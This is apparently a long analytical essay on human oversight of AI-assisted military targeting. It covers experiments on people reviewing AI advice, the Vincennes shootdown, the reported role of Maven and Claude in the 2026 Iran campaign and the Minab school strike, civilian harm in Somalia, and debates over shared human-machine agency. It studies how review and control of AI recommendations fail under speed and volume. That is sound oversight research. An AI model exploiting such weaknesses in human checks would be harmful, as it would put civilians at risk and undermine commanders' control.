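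Newer AI has not changed the overall pattern. Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026), in *AutoAnalysis*, used AI agents to collect and analyse 420 papers on generative AI, which produces text or images. People with AI did better than people alone by 0.53, but worse by 0.35 than whichever did better alone, the people or the AI. The second figure is based on only 171 of the 1,955 results, because few researchers had measured the AI by itself. Results varied so much between experiments that neither average predicts what would happen in a particular headquarters.

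These averages don't settle the case against human review, for two reasons. First, law or policy may require a person, in which case the useful comparison is between people using AI and people working alone, and AI clearly helps. Second, average accuracy treats all errors alike. A reviewer who wrongly rejects ten trucks as targets but stops one strike on a hospital lowers the accuracy score, even though the review exists to prevent such strikes.

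They do suggest asking which questions the person can answer better than the software. If the software recognises launchers better, second-guessing every "launcher" label could add errors. But an officer with a live radio report may know more than any image classifier about whether the crew is surrendering.

### The USS Vincennes

On 3 July 1988 the American cruiser USS Vincennes shot down Iran Air Flight 655 over the Persian Gulf, killing all 290 people on board. The ship's Aegis combat system used radar and computers to track aircraft. Kahn and colleagues cite the case as an example of algorithm aversion, writing that Aegis correctly identified the plane as a civilian airliner and the crew rejected that identification.

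The recorded data support part of that description. Aircraft carry transponders, which answer a radar signal with a code. Iran Chamber Society's *Shooting Down Iran Air Flight 655 [IR655]* describes data tapes that show the airliner climbing steadily and continuously sending a Mode III code. Both civilian and military aircraft use Mode III, so this code alone could not identify an airliner. According to Snopes, crew members reported a Mode II code associated with Iranian F-14 fighters, but none of the consoles showed one. Aegis displayed data that fitted a civilian flight, and it would be more accurate to say that the crew misread or misremembered the data than that they rejected a correct identification.

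The first official account repeated the errors. Admiral William Crowe, chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, initially said the plane had been diving at more than 500 miles per hour outside its normal air corridor. The Los Angeles Times' *Initial Information on Iran Airbus Crash Found Critically Inaccurate* reports that Rear Admiral William Fogarty's inquiry found it was climbing, at 400 to 475 miles per hour, inside the corridor. On 19 August, the defence secretary, Frank Carlucci, approved the findings, as amended by senior officers, in a memorandum at the front of the Department of Defense's *Investigation into the Circumstances Surrounding the Downing of Iran Air Flight 655* (1988).

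Leaks from the inquiry blamed the sailors. Time's *Blaming Men Not Machines* reported that under the pressure of combat they had misread radar data and passed faulty information to the captain, Will Rogers III. But the Los Angeles Times' *Iran Airbus Crash Tied to U.S. Errors* reported that Carlucci also announced Pentagon plans to modify the displays that show information on approaching targets, along with psychological testing for Aegis operators. A system's correct data are of little use if a frightened person can't take them in within a few minutes.

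Captain Rogers was a human reviewer who made the final decision, but his crew had given him a mistaken version of the data. A person who fully controls the order to fire can still have no control over whether the information behind it is true.

The opposite kind of accident happened in 2003, when two failures involving Patriot air-defence missiles killed three people. Horowitz and Kahn attribute the failures partly to faults in the system's automated tracking and identification. The established practice of leaving the automated settings on made these faults harder to catch. A rule such as "trust the machine" or "trust the crew" would have prevented one of these accidents and encouraged the other.

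### What might make reviewers better

A common proposal is to have people form their own judgement before they see the machine's. Holbrook and colleagues recommend trying this, or showing advice only when someone asks for it. They cite an experiment on planning healthy meals in which measures of this kind reduced overtrust. But their own participants committed to an answer before hearing the robot, as did both groups of cadets, and many changed it anyway. Judging first clearly isn't enough, though it may have helped. None of these studies tested that by including a group that saw the advice first.

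It would also take a lot of analysts' time in targeting, because they would have to search the video without any yellow boxes. An army could do this for a random sample of cases to learn how often its reviewers change their minds after seeing the software's answer and, where it can later establish the truth, how often the change was a mistake. That information would be useful even if the procedure improved no individual decision.

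The West Point results offer some support for training, though the experiment did not compare trained with untrained cadets. The curve in the nine-country study suggests that people with a little knowledge of AI may rely on it most. If so, a one-day course could make novices more trusting without making them better at spotting errors. Nobody has shown that this happens, since the survey compared different people and did not follow anyone through a course.

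Practice with a system that sometimes fails may help reviewers more than lectures about AI. Kahn and colleagues cite a 2016 review which found that people follow wrong advice more often when the automation is consistently accurate than when its accuracy varies. A reviewer who has seen 500 correct recommendations in a row has little reason to expect the next to be wrong. Planting known errors in exercises would give reviewers errors to find and give their commanders a record of who finds them. Reviewers would need more of this practice as the software improved.

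Cadets responded to information about the adviser's reliability, changing their answers in 8.5 percent of rounds when told it had been extensively tested and in 4.6 percent when told it was still being tested. The young members of the public barely distinguished between the two descriptions. Kahn and colleagues count this in the cadets' favour. However, the descriptions were unrelated to whether the advice was right, so the cadets were responding to an uninformative label. In a real headquarters, their habit would be sensible only if the testing had taken place under similar conditions and someone had reported the results honestly.

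Evidence on showing a confidence score or an explanation with each recommendation is mixed. The 2024 review by Vaccaro and colleagues found that neither made a significant difference to performance. In the 2026 analysis, people gained more over working alone when the AI provided explanations, but this is a correlation across very different experiments. A fluent explanation can also make a wrong answer more convincing. A confidence score helps only if someone has calibrated it against real results, and even then the reviewer needs other information.

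That is the argument for independent checks. In the invented example, a second reviewer who is as good as the first and makes unrelated mistakes would stop 16 of the 80 remaining wrong strikes and about 9 right ones, reducing the error rate to 6.8 percent. The second reviewer will stop far fewer wrong strikes if both reviewers rely on the same screen, a problem they would share with two classifiers that use the same phone records. Replacing both with one reviewer who has a separate source of information, such as an observer near the target, might achieve more. If that reviewer stopped 60 of the 100 wrong strikes and 9 right ones, the error rate would be 4.3 percent.

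A related idea is to divide the work so that a person and a machine each handle the part they do better, instead of both answering the same question. In the 2026 analysis, Vaccaro and colleagues found better results where people and AI split a task in some way, although they warn that the experiments may have differed in other respects. The earlier review found only three experiments that had assigned separate parts in advance, too few for a firm conclusion. In targeting, software could search the images while a person who did not choose the target looks for reasons not to strike it.

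The result of an independent check must also reach the person who fires. Another American ship, the USS Sides, was tracking Flight 655 and correctly judged it non-hostile, but only seconds before the Vincennes launched the missiles that killed all 290 people on board. *Constitutive vs. Corrective* (2026), a paper on human involvement in AI systems, argues that people need the capacity, information and authority to be effective, as well as the right position in the chain of decisions.

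## Speed, volume and the Minab school strike

Checking a target takes time, so staff who control a slow campaign well can control a fast one badly, even with the same software. In an invented example, ten reviewers each work eight hours a day, and one in ten of the targets their software recommends is wrong. With 50 targets a day, they have 96 minutes for each and miss 1 of the 5 wrong ones. With 1,000 targets a day, they have less than 5 minutes for each and miss 80 of the 100 wrong ones.

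The number of targets grew 20-fold and the number of mistakes 80-fold. If the reviewers never stop a correct strike, about 2 percent of strikes hit a wrong target on the slow day and 8 percent on the fast day. Testing the software by itself would show the same 10 percent error rate on both days.

Hiring 190 more reviewers would restore the 96 minutes, though 20 wrong targets a day would still get through. A headquarters that can't hire could choose which targets to check. If the 50 targets with the oldest intelligence included 40 of the wrong ones, spending the whole day on those 50 would catch 32 mistakes, 12 more than a hurried look at all 1,000. The reviewers would need to know how old each file is and have permission to hold a target back.

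### The opening of the Iran campaign

The United States and Israel went to war with Iran on 28 February 2026. US forces struck more than 1,000 targets on the first day, according to Defense One (2026), or about one every 86 seconds. The two-day total in WDEF's *U.S. struck more than 1,250 targets in first 48 hours* implies that the second day was much slower. US Central Command (CENTCOM), which runs American operations in the Middle East, reported about 6,000 targets after 13 days in its *Operation Epic Fury Fact Sheet* (2026). A later CENTCOM fact sheet gives more than 13,000 by 6 April, the 38th day, or about 340 a day on average.

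These figures count strikes, and the decisions behind the first thousand took much longer than a day. General Dan Caine, chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, said the opening attack followed months and in some cases years of planning against this set of targets, according to Sentinel Assam. The Washington Post's *Iranian school was on U.S. target list* (2026) reports that the military also added hundreds of locations in the last weeks before the war. The opening day of a planned war could in principle be the most carefully checked, because staff have less time for targets they find once the fighting has started.

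During the planning, the Maven Smart System suggested targets, ranked them by importance and supplied their coordinates. Two people familiar with its use told the Washington Post that Maven and Claude together had turned weeks of battle planning into real-time operations. Admiral Brad Cooper, the head of Central Command, said AI tools had cut some processes from hours or days to seconds. He added that humans would always make the final decision on what to shoot.

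Accounts differ on what Claude itself did. The Decoder's *The US military used AI to pick thousands of targets* repeats earlier reports that Claude suggested roughly 1,000 targets on the first day. That is close to the number the US struck, so someone may have confused targets suggested with targets hit. The New York Times (2026) reports that Claude doesn't directly create targets but helps to identify points of interest for intelligence officers. Albergotti (2026), in *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike*, describes it as scanning and summarising documents. The difference between these roles may be smaller than it sounds, because a summary that draws an officer's attention to one building among hundreds has much the same effect as a suggestion.

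The Pentagon was short of people who might have caught mistakes. Congress had created an office there to prevent accidental attacks on civilians, but the defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, dramatically scaled it back, according to an NPR report carried by Michigan Public (2026). Jack Shanahan, a retired general who led the Pentagon's early AI work, told the Los Angeles Times that targeting had declined as a career over two decades of counterterrorism, and that in 2017 he could barely find people to do it. A person familiar with targeting told the Washington Post that the volume of data and targets could have overwhelmed the analysts at Central Command. Outsiders don't know how many people reviewed the Iranian targets or how long they spent on each, so they can't tell how thorough the checks were.

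### How a school stayed on the target list

The Shajareh Tayyebeh elementary school in Minab, a town in southern Iran, occupied a building that once belonged to a naval base of the Islamic Revolutionary Guard Corps, a branch of Iran's armed forces. Satellite images examined by The New York Times show that the building was fenced off from the base between 2013 and 2016. The watchtowers near it disappeared, three public entrances opened, a sports field was painted on the asphalt, and the walls were painted blue and pink. Reuters' *Bombed Iranian girls' school had vivid website and yearslong online presence* shows that an internet search could also have found the school.

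A letter of 13 July from 25 members of the U.S. Senate (2026) summarises press reports on the military's inquiry. According to these reports, an American analyst realised in 2019 that the old naval building was probably now a school. The analyst recorded this in a digital tool that had no link to the database from which the military develops its targets. Staff reviewed the site several more times in later years, but nobody updated the database.

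That database dates from the 1980s and still depends heavily on people typing in changes, according to The Decoder's summary of a Los Angeles Times report. Its automated replacement is years behind schedule. Each target has one agency responsible for keeping its information current, in this case probably either Central Command's intelligence staff or the Defense Intelligence Agency (DIA), which maintains the database. The DIA had historically paid more attention to Iran's missiles, China and North Korea than to Iran's navy, The New York Times reports, which may help explain why the entry for an old naval site went uncorrected.

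A more accurate image classifier would not have helped unless someone had run it on new pictures of the building. Software that takes its targets from a database can rank a target and match it to a weapon without error even when the database entry is false.

CNN reported on 7 July, citing three sources, that senior officers had also received more general warnings that the intelligence behind their Iranian targets was years old and needed rechecking. The New Arab's *US ignored intelligence warnings before deadly Minab school strike, report reveals* (2026) describes these warnings as alerts built into the Pentagon's target-development platform. According to Common Dreams, two of the sources said commanders ignored them for "expediency", because they didn't want to significantly delay the target lists at the start of the war.

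Wartime pressure does little to excuse this, because Washington helped to choose the date. Even if there were good reasons to keep to it, such as surprise, the building wasn't going to move, and commanders could have left it off the first day's list until someone had looked at a recent picture. The difficulty was probably the number of such targets. Reviewers can check the flagged targets if one file in fifty carries a warning, but if most files do, checking them all would mean postponing the war or shrinking it. Knowing how many targets carried the warning would therefore help a great deal in explaining how commanders came to ignore it.

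Further checks should have followed. Military lawyers review proposed targets, and approval usually comes from a three-star commander, a former senior defence official told the Washington Post. Albergotti's sources said reviewers normally look at each target again in the last 24 to 48 hours, and can ask for software to compare new satellite images with old ones if something seems odd, but a reviewer working from the old file had little reason to think anything was odd. Doctrine also includes an optional step, target vetting, in which staff check the accuracy of the underlying intelligence. A former senior intelligence official told the Los Angeles Times that skipping it on the first day of a campaign would be unthinkable, but it is unclear whether Central Command carried it out.

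It is also unclear who approved the target and what that person thought it was. One of the Washington Post's sources said the military had identified the building as a factory. Another knew that an arms depot in the same area was on the target list. People briefed on the inquiry told The New York Times only that the DIA had coded the school as a military target.

### The strike and the number of dead

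The provincial governor said the missiles hit at about 10:45 in the morning, an hour after the bombing of Iran began. Abdollah Karyanipak, whose account appeared in the Washington Post, remembered a later time. The school had phoned parents to ask them to collect their children, and he arrived at about 11:20. He was waiting at the front door for his sons, aged 7 and 8, when the first missile struck, and both boys died.

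Counts of the dead vary.

| Source of the count | Total dead | Children |
|---|---|---|
| Iranian officials, in The New York Times | at least 175 | most |
| Iranian state media, in CNN's reporting | 182 | 168 |
| US senators' letter, citing reports | at least 175 | about 120 |
| Airwars | at least 157 | the vast majority |

Airwars (2026), a group that records civilian casualties, also counts at least 95 wounded. Its total is the best documented because it identified victims by name and reconstructed their family trees. That total is a minimum, so it doesn't contradict the higher ones. The sources disagree more about the number of children, with state media reporting about 48 more than the senators' letter.

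### Whether people or AI made the mistake

President Trump at first blamed Iran. On 11 March The New York Times reported that a preliminary military inquiry had found the United States responsible. The missile was a Tomahawk, which no other country in the war uses. Investigators had considered whether AI models or other data-processing software were at fault. Officials said new technology was unlikely to be the cause and attributed the strike to a kind of human error common in war.

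Albergotti makes a stronger case for the same view. The base would have been a deliberate target, chosen in advance from a list the US had built up over decades, whereas the military uses AI mostly to find unknown or moving targets. Albergotti blames the intelligence analysts who missed the changes or failed to record them, and argues that AI would probably have done better, because software could have compared satellite images or searched the web for the address.

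Much of this argument is inference. The former officers described how the US normally selects such targets, which is only indirect evidence of how it selected this one. The claim that AI would have caught the error is also inference, because nobody is known to have run such a check. But the argument is right that the false record came first and that people had years to correct it.

Later reporting gives AI a larger role. Chennamkulath (2026), in *How an AI-assisted ‘Kill Chain’ led to the Minab school strike*, summarises a Bloomberg investigation published in September. Officials familiar with the Pentagon's inquiry told Bloomberg that the inquiry had found compressed timelines and heavy reliance on AI-enabled systems, as well as outdated intelligence and a wrong classification of the site. Bloomberg also reported that Maven had recommended the school site as a target, according to EconoTimes'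 *Petraeus Says He Believes Human Made Final Call in AI-Assisted Minab Strike* (2026). In October David Petraeus, a retired general, said that AI had helped with the targeting but that he believed a human had made the final decision.

Most of these accounts can be true together. Analysts left a false record in place, Maven recommended a site based on it, commanders set aside the warnings, and an officer approved the strike. The main disagreement is about how much difference the software made. Mistakes of this kind can happen without AI. In 1999, during the Kosovo war, the CIA used old maps and mistook the Chinese embassy in Belgrade for the headquarters of a Yugoslav arms agency. It gave the location to the US military, whose planners assumed the CIA had verified the site, and the strike killed three Chinese citizens.

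AI could have made such a mistake more likely in two ways. It let a limited staff handle many more targets, which left less time for each. It may also have made an old entry look new. An officer who sees a site on a list that Maven produced last week could easily assume the evidence was just as recent, even if it was only a label from before the fence went up. Neither effect is proven for Minab. Bloomberg's sources describe heavy reliance on AI in general, and the public evidence doesn't show what the approving officer saw.

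Automation bias can explain why commanders reportedly relied too much on Maven's recommendations, but not why they reportedly bypassed automated alerts. A simpler explanation for both is that commanders wanted to finish the target lists, so they accepted output that lengthened the lists and ignored output that would have delayed them. If so, training officers to be more sceptical of AI would not have been enough. They would also have needed superiors willing to accept a shorter list.

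### The unpublished inquiry

The military had evidence almost immediately that the site of the school had been hit, a US official told the Associated Press (2026). Analysts normally assess a strike in three stages. The first two, which cover simple questions such as whether the missile hit its intended target, were complete within a week. In the third, analysts typically from the Defense Intelligence Agency review all the relevant images and intelligence. As of early July, nobody had ordered that stage, according to Cohen's CNN report, *US military hasn’t conducted standard review of intelligence tied to strike*.

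A US official told CNN that a separate inquiry by a general from outside Central Command was meant to replace the third stage. Another CNN source said the two could have run side by side, and that senior leaders didn't want a repeat of the previous year, when a DIA review of US strikes on Iranian nuclear sites contradicted Trump's claim to have "obliterated" them. The DIA's director later lost his job.

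The general submitted a report in April. On 19 May Cooper told Congress that the investigation was "coming to an end", according to Bloomberg Government's *Iranian Girls School Investigation Near End, Centcom Chief Says* (2026). In July officials explained the delay by saying that the failures went back years and needed more study. By October the report had been nearly finished for months, but Hegseth's advisers had told staff that it would not be released until after the 3 November elections at the earliest, according to Bloomberg as cited in Crust News' *Hegseth Buries the Minab School Report Until After the Midterms* (2026). A UN mission has reported 157 deaths and found grounds to believe that the strike was a war crime, according to EconoTimes.

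Secrecy affects control as well as blame. Cohen's sources said Central Command let only a handful of officers see what investigators had learned from interviews, although commanders still attacking Iran could have used it to avoid similar mistakes. US forces struck roughly 12,000 more targets in the five weeks after Minab. If other entries in the database were equally old, each of those strikes carried some of the same risk.

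Publication could also settle much of the argument about AI. The most useful details would be when the site entered the strike list, whether Maven had recommended or ranked it, which warnings appeared on whose screen, and how long the approving officer spent reviewing it. Confirming that a human made the final decision would settle very little, since hardly anyone disputes it.

### Adding AI checks after Minab

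Central Command has since tightened its targeting procedures and expanded its use of AI to verify intelligence, according to The Yeshiva World's *TARGETING OVERHAUL* (2026). The Decoder reports that some targeting experts suggest going further by connecting the separate databases and having software compare each target with public services such as Google Maps, so that people can look into any mismatch.

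The case for this is good. In the invented example, if a program flags 90 of the 100 wrong targets and 45 of the 900 right ones, the ten reviewers can spend about 36 minutes on each of the 135 flagged targets, instead of less than 5 minutes on each of the 1,000. If they recognise 60 percent of the flagged wrong targets, they catch 54, and 46 get through instead of 80. A school with a website and a painted sports field is the sort of target such a program should flag.

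Commanders might use the time saved to strike more targets. With 2,000 targets a day and the same rates, 92 wrong ones would get through, more than before anyone added the program. In practice the rates would probably be worse, because the reviewers would have half as long for each flagged target.

An extra alert also does little if officers can ignore it, as they reportedly did before Minab. If a target with outdated intelligence stays on the list with a warning beside it, a commander in a hurry can leave it there by doing nothing. Removing the target by default until a named person clears it would require the commander to make an explicit decision to put it back.

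In July, two Democrats and a Republican in the House, Don Beyer, Sara Jacobs and Tom Barrett, introduced the Human Authority over Autonomous Weapons Act. It would require commanders to verify AI-generated targets with a source that isn't AI, according to Axios' *Bipartisan lawmakers push human oversight of AI weapons* (2026). This would guard against one program approving another's mistake, but it might not have saved the school. An officer could have met the requirement by checking Maven's recommendation against the old DIA record, which wasn't AI. The two would have agreed, since the recommendation may well have come from that record. The officer needed a recent source independent of the record, whether a person or a program supplied it.

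On 16 September, witnesses told a congressional hearing that human approval may not be enough to ensure control over decisions made with AI, according to *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn* (Oliverio, 2026). This was probably the hearing announced in the Tom Lantos Human Rights Commission's *Artificial Intelligence in the Military Domain*. That notice lists witnesses from Amnesty International, Human Rights Watch, the Carnegie Endowment and other organisations, and describes the erosion of meaningful human control as a growing concern.

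Shanahan, who helped bring AI into American targeting, accepts much of this. He told the Washington Post that as the pace of a war rises, there have to be checks to catch mistaken targets, and that getting current, accurate data into the model had been the biggest challenge since Maven's early days. He also told the Los Angeles Times that a command has no excuse for failing to verify its intelligence.

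### Civilian deaths in Somalia after Maven arrived

A single strike can't show whether AI makes civilian deaths more or less common. In *Maven's dawn*, an Airwars investigation published with The Intercept, Shabibi (2026) examines this question in Somalia, where the US had been fighting the armed group al-Shabaab with drone strikes and raids for more than a decade. Maven reached US special forces at Baledogle airbase in December 2017. Its models had first been trained on thousands of hours of drone footage from Somalia. Colin Carroll, who led Maven's integration, called the country "more of a free-for-all" than better-known American wars.

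Shabibi compares US strikes before and after Maven's arrival and finds that civilian harm rose, with no evidence that the software reduced it. This undermines the claim that Maven has been shown to protect civilians, but it doesn't establish that Maven caused the increase, because the rules had changed nine months earlier.

In March 2017 Trump reportedly designated parts of Somalia as areas of active hostilities. According to The Intercept (2020), this removed a rule requiring near certainty that a strike would not harm civilians. For most of Barack Obama's presidency, US forces could target suspected al-Shabaab members only if they were judged to threaten the United States. The new directive let US forces kill anyone they deemed a member, with less prior coordination between military and intelligence agencies, according to The Nation's *Inside the Secretive US Air Campaign In Somalia*. These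 changes alone would probably lead to more strikes and more civilian deaths.

Older Airwars figures show how much the number of strikes matters. Garowe Online's *Under Trump, US military Ops in Somalia caused mass civilian deaths* gives 276 strikes or ground operations in Trump's first term and 67 under the previous two presidents. The estimated minimum civilian death toll was 134 to 174 in Trump's term and 59 to 157 in the earlier period. Total deaths probably rose even though deaths per operation fell from a range of 0.9 to 2.3 to a range of 0.5 to 0.6.

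It would also be premature to take the lower rate as evidence that Maven improved accuracy. Trump's term includes about eleven months before Maven arrived, and looser rules may have led to many more small strikes on one or two people, which would lower the average without any gain in accuracy. For people living under the strikes, the total matters more than the rate. If software halves civilian deaths per strike but the military strikes four times as often, twice as many civilians die.

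The months from March to December 2017 could help separate the effect of the looser rules from that of Maven, since US forces had the rules by then but not yet the software. A rise in deaths per strike during those months would point to the rules, and a further rise after December would point more towards Maven. Nine months of strikes in one country is a small sample, though, and commanders may have taken time to start using the looser rules. Comparing strikes that used Maven with strikes in the same months that didn't would give much better evidence. The Pentagon could make that comparison, but it has kept even the number of Maven-assisted strikes in Iraq and Syria classified.

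A correct detection can still contribute to civilian deaths. During the 2019 raid in Syria on Abu Bakr al-Baghdadi, the leader of the Islamic State, most American surveillance was focused on his compound. Maven detected a nearby vehicle that human observers had missed, and the ground commander called in an attack. A survivor named Barakat, who lost his right arm, said he and two friends were driving home from work at an olive press. Both friends died. The US military rejected his claim and never released the results of a second review. If Barakat is right, Maven correctly detected a vehicle, and the commander had very little time to find out who was in it.

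## The claim that people and systems decide together

In the al-Baghdadi raid, Maven detected a vehicle and the ground commander called in the attack. Some scholars argue that the software and the commander produced the target together, because the software picked out the vehicle, the commander saw it as a threat, and neither step alone would have produced something to attack. They reject both of the usual descriptions of such an event, which are that the commander decided and Maven was a tool, or that Maven in effect decided and the commander signed off.

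In the view known as distributed agency, people and machines share the capacity to decide and act. Many of its proponents also call the relationship co-constitutive, meaning that each side helps to make the other what it is. Engineers and officers shape the software, which in turn shapes what its users notice and what they come to regard as a threat or a good option.

### Influence or ingredient

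The claim has a causal version and a much stronger constitutive one. In the causal version, the machine influences a judgement that the person could have formed without it. An officer leans towards striking one truck, sees that the screen ranks another higher, and changes her mind. Hardly anyone disputes that this happens, and the experiments on advice measured how often.

In the constitutive version, the machine's outputs are part of the judgement itself. Suppose the officer concludes that a truck is the most urgent target in the district after comparing it with 29 other vehicles that a program selected for her. Without the program's list, she could not have formed even a rough version of that judgement, because she has never seen the district.

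Pfaff's US Army War College monograph *Fighting with Data* (2026) gives an older example. Certified pilots know how to fly, but they can't carry the whole mental load unaided, so a checklist holds part of what it takes to fly the plane. Pfaff thinks AI similarly redistributes the thinking in a headquarters. Machines do more of the sorting and matching, and staff spend less time assembling information and more time working out what it means. Pfaff watched the 18th Airborne Corps experiment with AI-enabled targeting for four years, and reports that its staff often described the experience as "fighting with data".

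An army could test which version of the claim applies by switching the system off during an exercise and asking the officer the same question again. If she answers more slowly or differently, the system was influencing her. If she can't answer, or can only repeat categories she learned from the screen, it was supplying part of the judgement.

### What its defenders hold

Bode, a professor of international relations at the University of Southern Denmark, argues in *Human-Machine Interaction and Human Agency in the Military Domain* (2025) that agency lies in the relations between people and technology, not in either alone. She also doubts that anyone can cleanly separate the machine's part from the human part, because a model already contains its designers' choices and the work of the people who labelled its data. She describes a spectrum from human to machine agency and wants armed forces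 to work out where each of their practices falls on it. She is less worried by a practice near the machine end if it processes data than if it nominates targets.

Bode (2025), in *Emerging Norms around Military Applications of AI*, describes how navies began automating air defence systems in the 1960s because operators seemed too slow to stop low-flying missiles. Operators went from active controllers to passive supervisors, often with only seconds to authorise fire. In her view, states' decades of building and using such systems gradually made a reduced human role seem appropriate. If she is right, officers now judge whether a person has enough control by a standard that came partly from the use of earlier machines.

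Elke Schwarz, of Queen Mary University of London, disputes the assumption that technology is neutral and passive until people use it. Schwarz's paper *Autonomous weapons systems, Artificial Intelligence and the problem of meaningful human control* describes the operator as "an interactive element within the artificial system". The system sets the pace and format of the information and prompts the operator to act. It cannot take account of things that are hard to turn into data, and relations such as friendship and enmity are much harder to label than chairs or cats.

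Schwarz argues that moral agency "must fall fully to the human" and is not shared with the machine, because only people can feel pity for an enemy or forgive one. But to exercise it, a person needs adequate knowledge and her own way of deciding, and Schwarz argues that fast, opaque systems undermine both. The person therefore keeps full moral responsibility while losing what she needs to act on it, and Schwarz doubts that anyone can have morally meaningful control of such weapons.

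The political geographer Louise Amoore, who wrote the book *Cloud Ethics* (2020), asks who "the human" was in the first place. In a recorded conversation, UNSW Centre for Ideas' *Cloud Ethics*, Amoore recalls interviewing surgeons who operated with robots and said "we" to mean the team and the robot. Another example is a British police algorithm that estimates the risk of releasing someone after an arrest. It draws on many thousands of past custody decisions and their outcomes, so the officers who made those decisions have a part in each new case. Coyne (2021), in *Ethics and feature detection*, quotes Amoore applying this to weapons that learn from past human actions and asking "who precisely is the figure of the human in the loop?"

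Legal scholars have also taken up the idea. The Lieber Institute's *Deciding with AI Systems* (2025), an essay by Anna Greipl of the Geneva Academy, argues that the law of war assumes an ideal decision-maker who reasons neutrally and controls technology from outside. Greipl thinks that neither such a person nor a neutral system exists. For example, software that looks for threats in the way people walk may flag a civilian whose disability gives her an unusual gait. If the officer also finds her movements suspicious, neither is likely to correct the other. The essay warns that legal reasoning could drift towards optimisation in this way without the people involved noticing. An officer might start by asking whether an attack is lawful and end up asking whether its score is high enough.

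### How users and models change each other

The claim that people and systems decide together has little substance unless people and models change each other over time. They could do so in four ways, and the evidence is stronger for some than for others.

Approvals can become training data. The invented reviewer received 1,000 recommendations, 100 of them wrong, and approved 971, including 80 of the wrong ones. If engineers count every approval as a correct answer, the system scores 97.1 percent, although only 90 percent of its recommendations were right. A new version trained on the approvals will learn from 80 mistakes labelled as good targets. The next reviewer, hearing of a 97 percent record, has less reason to look closely, which would push the score up further.

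The clearest real examples are civilian. Besides the custody algorithm, Amoore describes visa systems in which a decision on one applicant affects later decisions on strangers whom the software groups with that applicant. On military systems, Scale AI's *Agentic Warfare* recommends permanent human review to stop models from degrading. Scale AI sells AI to armed forces, so its advice is weak evidence of what they do, but any army that follows it will feed its reviewers' habits into its models. Human judgement did shape Lavender, which learned a loose definition of a Hamas member from its training data. The published interviews do not establish whether officers' approvals were also fed back into it.

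In military cases, strikes also change what the sensors record next. Ukraine's drones encountered fewer vehicles and more infantry after Russia adapted to them, and the bombing of Gaza led people to change phones and addresses, which could reportedly raise their Lavender ratings. Fitzgerald (2025), in *Death by Data*, sees this as typical of data-driven violence, in which analysts use old data, stripped of its context, to shape the future.

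The loop can preserve a mistake even when the enemy does nothing. Suppose two valleys hide the same number of launchers, and a staff arbitrarily gives the first valley 60 of its 100 drone hours and the second the other 40. The drones find six launchers in the first valley and four in the second. If the staff assign next week's hours in proportion to what they found, the first valley gets 60 again. Each week, the first valley will look 50% more dangerous than the second, only because the drones spent longer searching it.

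Staff may also learn to ask questions that the system can answer. An officer who wants to know whether a town will resist might settle for the number of vehicles that have left it, because the software can count those. RUSI's *Human-Machine Teaming's Shared Cognition Changes How War is Made* predicts that decision support will favour things that can be counted. *Machine learning political orders* (Amoore, 2022) argues more broadly that these systems reduce many-sided political questions to a single output. Both are arguments rather than measurements, and *AI Command and Staff* (Wilcox and Metcalf, 2026) describes the true effect of generative AI on human thinking and decisions as unexplored. The closest evidence is the complaint that Ukraine's points table sets crews' priorities, but that table assigns rewards and is not a learned model.

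Software could also shape soldiers' thinking for the better, by prompting questions they might not have asked. In a scenario Pfaff invents, a model flags a group of armoured vehicles because their spacing fits neither attack nor defence. Soldiers who might have ignored the vehicles start to wonder whether they are a feint or are guarding something, and look for radio signals that would tell them.

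In the last loop, people lose skills they do not use. Schwarz fears that officers who mostly choose among recommendations will lose the ability to make moral judgements about killing. Bode's statement to a UN meeting in Geneva, *The Life Cycle of AI in the Military Domain (Part 2)* (2026), recommends that users cross-check outputs against other sources, partly to prevent "deskilling and cognitive erosion". Neither offers measurements. Air defence has a related problem, in which operators with little to do between alarms lose track of the situation, but their attention can return within minutes, while a lost skill may take months to rebuild. An army could measure skill loss by having the same analysts work without the software once a year.

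### Reasons, maps and excuses

Critics object that only people have reasons and can answer for them. Wood (2026), in *Autonomous and AI-enabled systems*, argues that machines carry out processes and do not decide anything. His example is a smart thermostat that keeps an office comfortable for its owner. One day the owner wears a thick sweater, so the thermostat cools the room, and a visiting colleague with a medical condition falls ill. Although the thermostat adjusted itself in ways the owner didn't follow, it would be odd to say that the two of them decided to make the colleague ill, when the owner forgot about him.

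This is a good reason not to speak of a machine as a partner in the decision. It doesn't refute the constitutive version, which doesn't require the machine to have reasons. A pilot's competence can depend on a checklist, though a checklist has no reasons. Bode's Geneva statement doesn't depend on machine agency either. It describes a "two-sided relationship" and defines human agency as an intentional capacity. The thermostat is also an easy case because its owner knows what a warm room feels like, whereas a commander who learns from a screen that a man is a militant may have no other way of knowing.

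A second objection is that distributed agency isn't new. Staffs, maps and doctrine have always shaped what commanders see, and Wood points out that standard procedures have long spread control of weapons over many people. Defenders largely accept this history, and Schwarz writes that people in technologically advanced militaries have always worked inside such systems. But if every map distributes agency, the term doesn't identify anything special about AI.

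Defenders can still point to a difference in how far an officer can question the source. Schwarz observes that someone who receives a suspect order from a human commander probably knows something about that commander's background and prejudices, and can judge whether to challenge it. An officer rarely knows as much about a model's training data. A model retrained on its users' choices also changes with use, unlike a printed map. Human staffs adapt to their commander too, sometimes far too eagerly, so the difference is one of degree. It is greatest for opaque systems that are retrained often, and small for a program that calculates fuel.

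The most practical worry is that describing agency as shared will excuse the people in charge. If a strike emerged from a network of analysts, engineers and software, each person can blame the rest of the network. Defenders of the idea intend the opposite. In *On Intuition*, Amoore criticises legal cases for seeking one surgeon or one drone pilot to hold accountable, and in the UNSW conversation describes the many people behind a model as extra points at which to ask about responsibility. Bode borrows the term "moral crumple zone" for an operator who is blamed for decisions he had little control over, much as the front of a car absorbs a crash.

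People can use the claim that humans and systems decide together to excuse or to assign blame, depending on how specific they are. Saying "the system produced the strike" excuses everyone involved. Someone who names who lowered Lavender's threshold, who labelled its training data, who raised the limit on civilian deaths and who gave the final approval holds four people or groups responsible instead of the usual one. Each did something particular, and contributing to a death together doesn't divide the blame into small, equal shares.

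### Extending a will or giving it up

Wood sorts these cases differently. A system is "will-extending" when a person chooses an aim, understands the system and uses it to carry out that aim. It is "will-offloading" when the person lets the system's output replace their own judgement. On this view, an autonomous weapon can leave a person more control than a decision-support system does.

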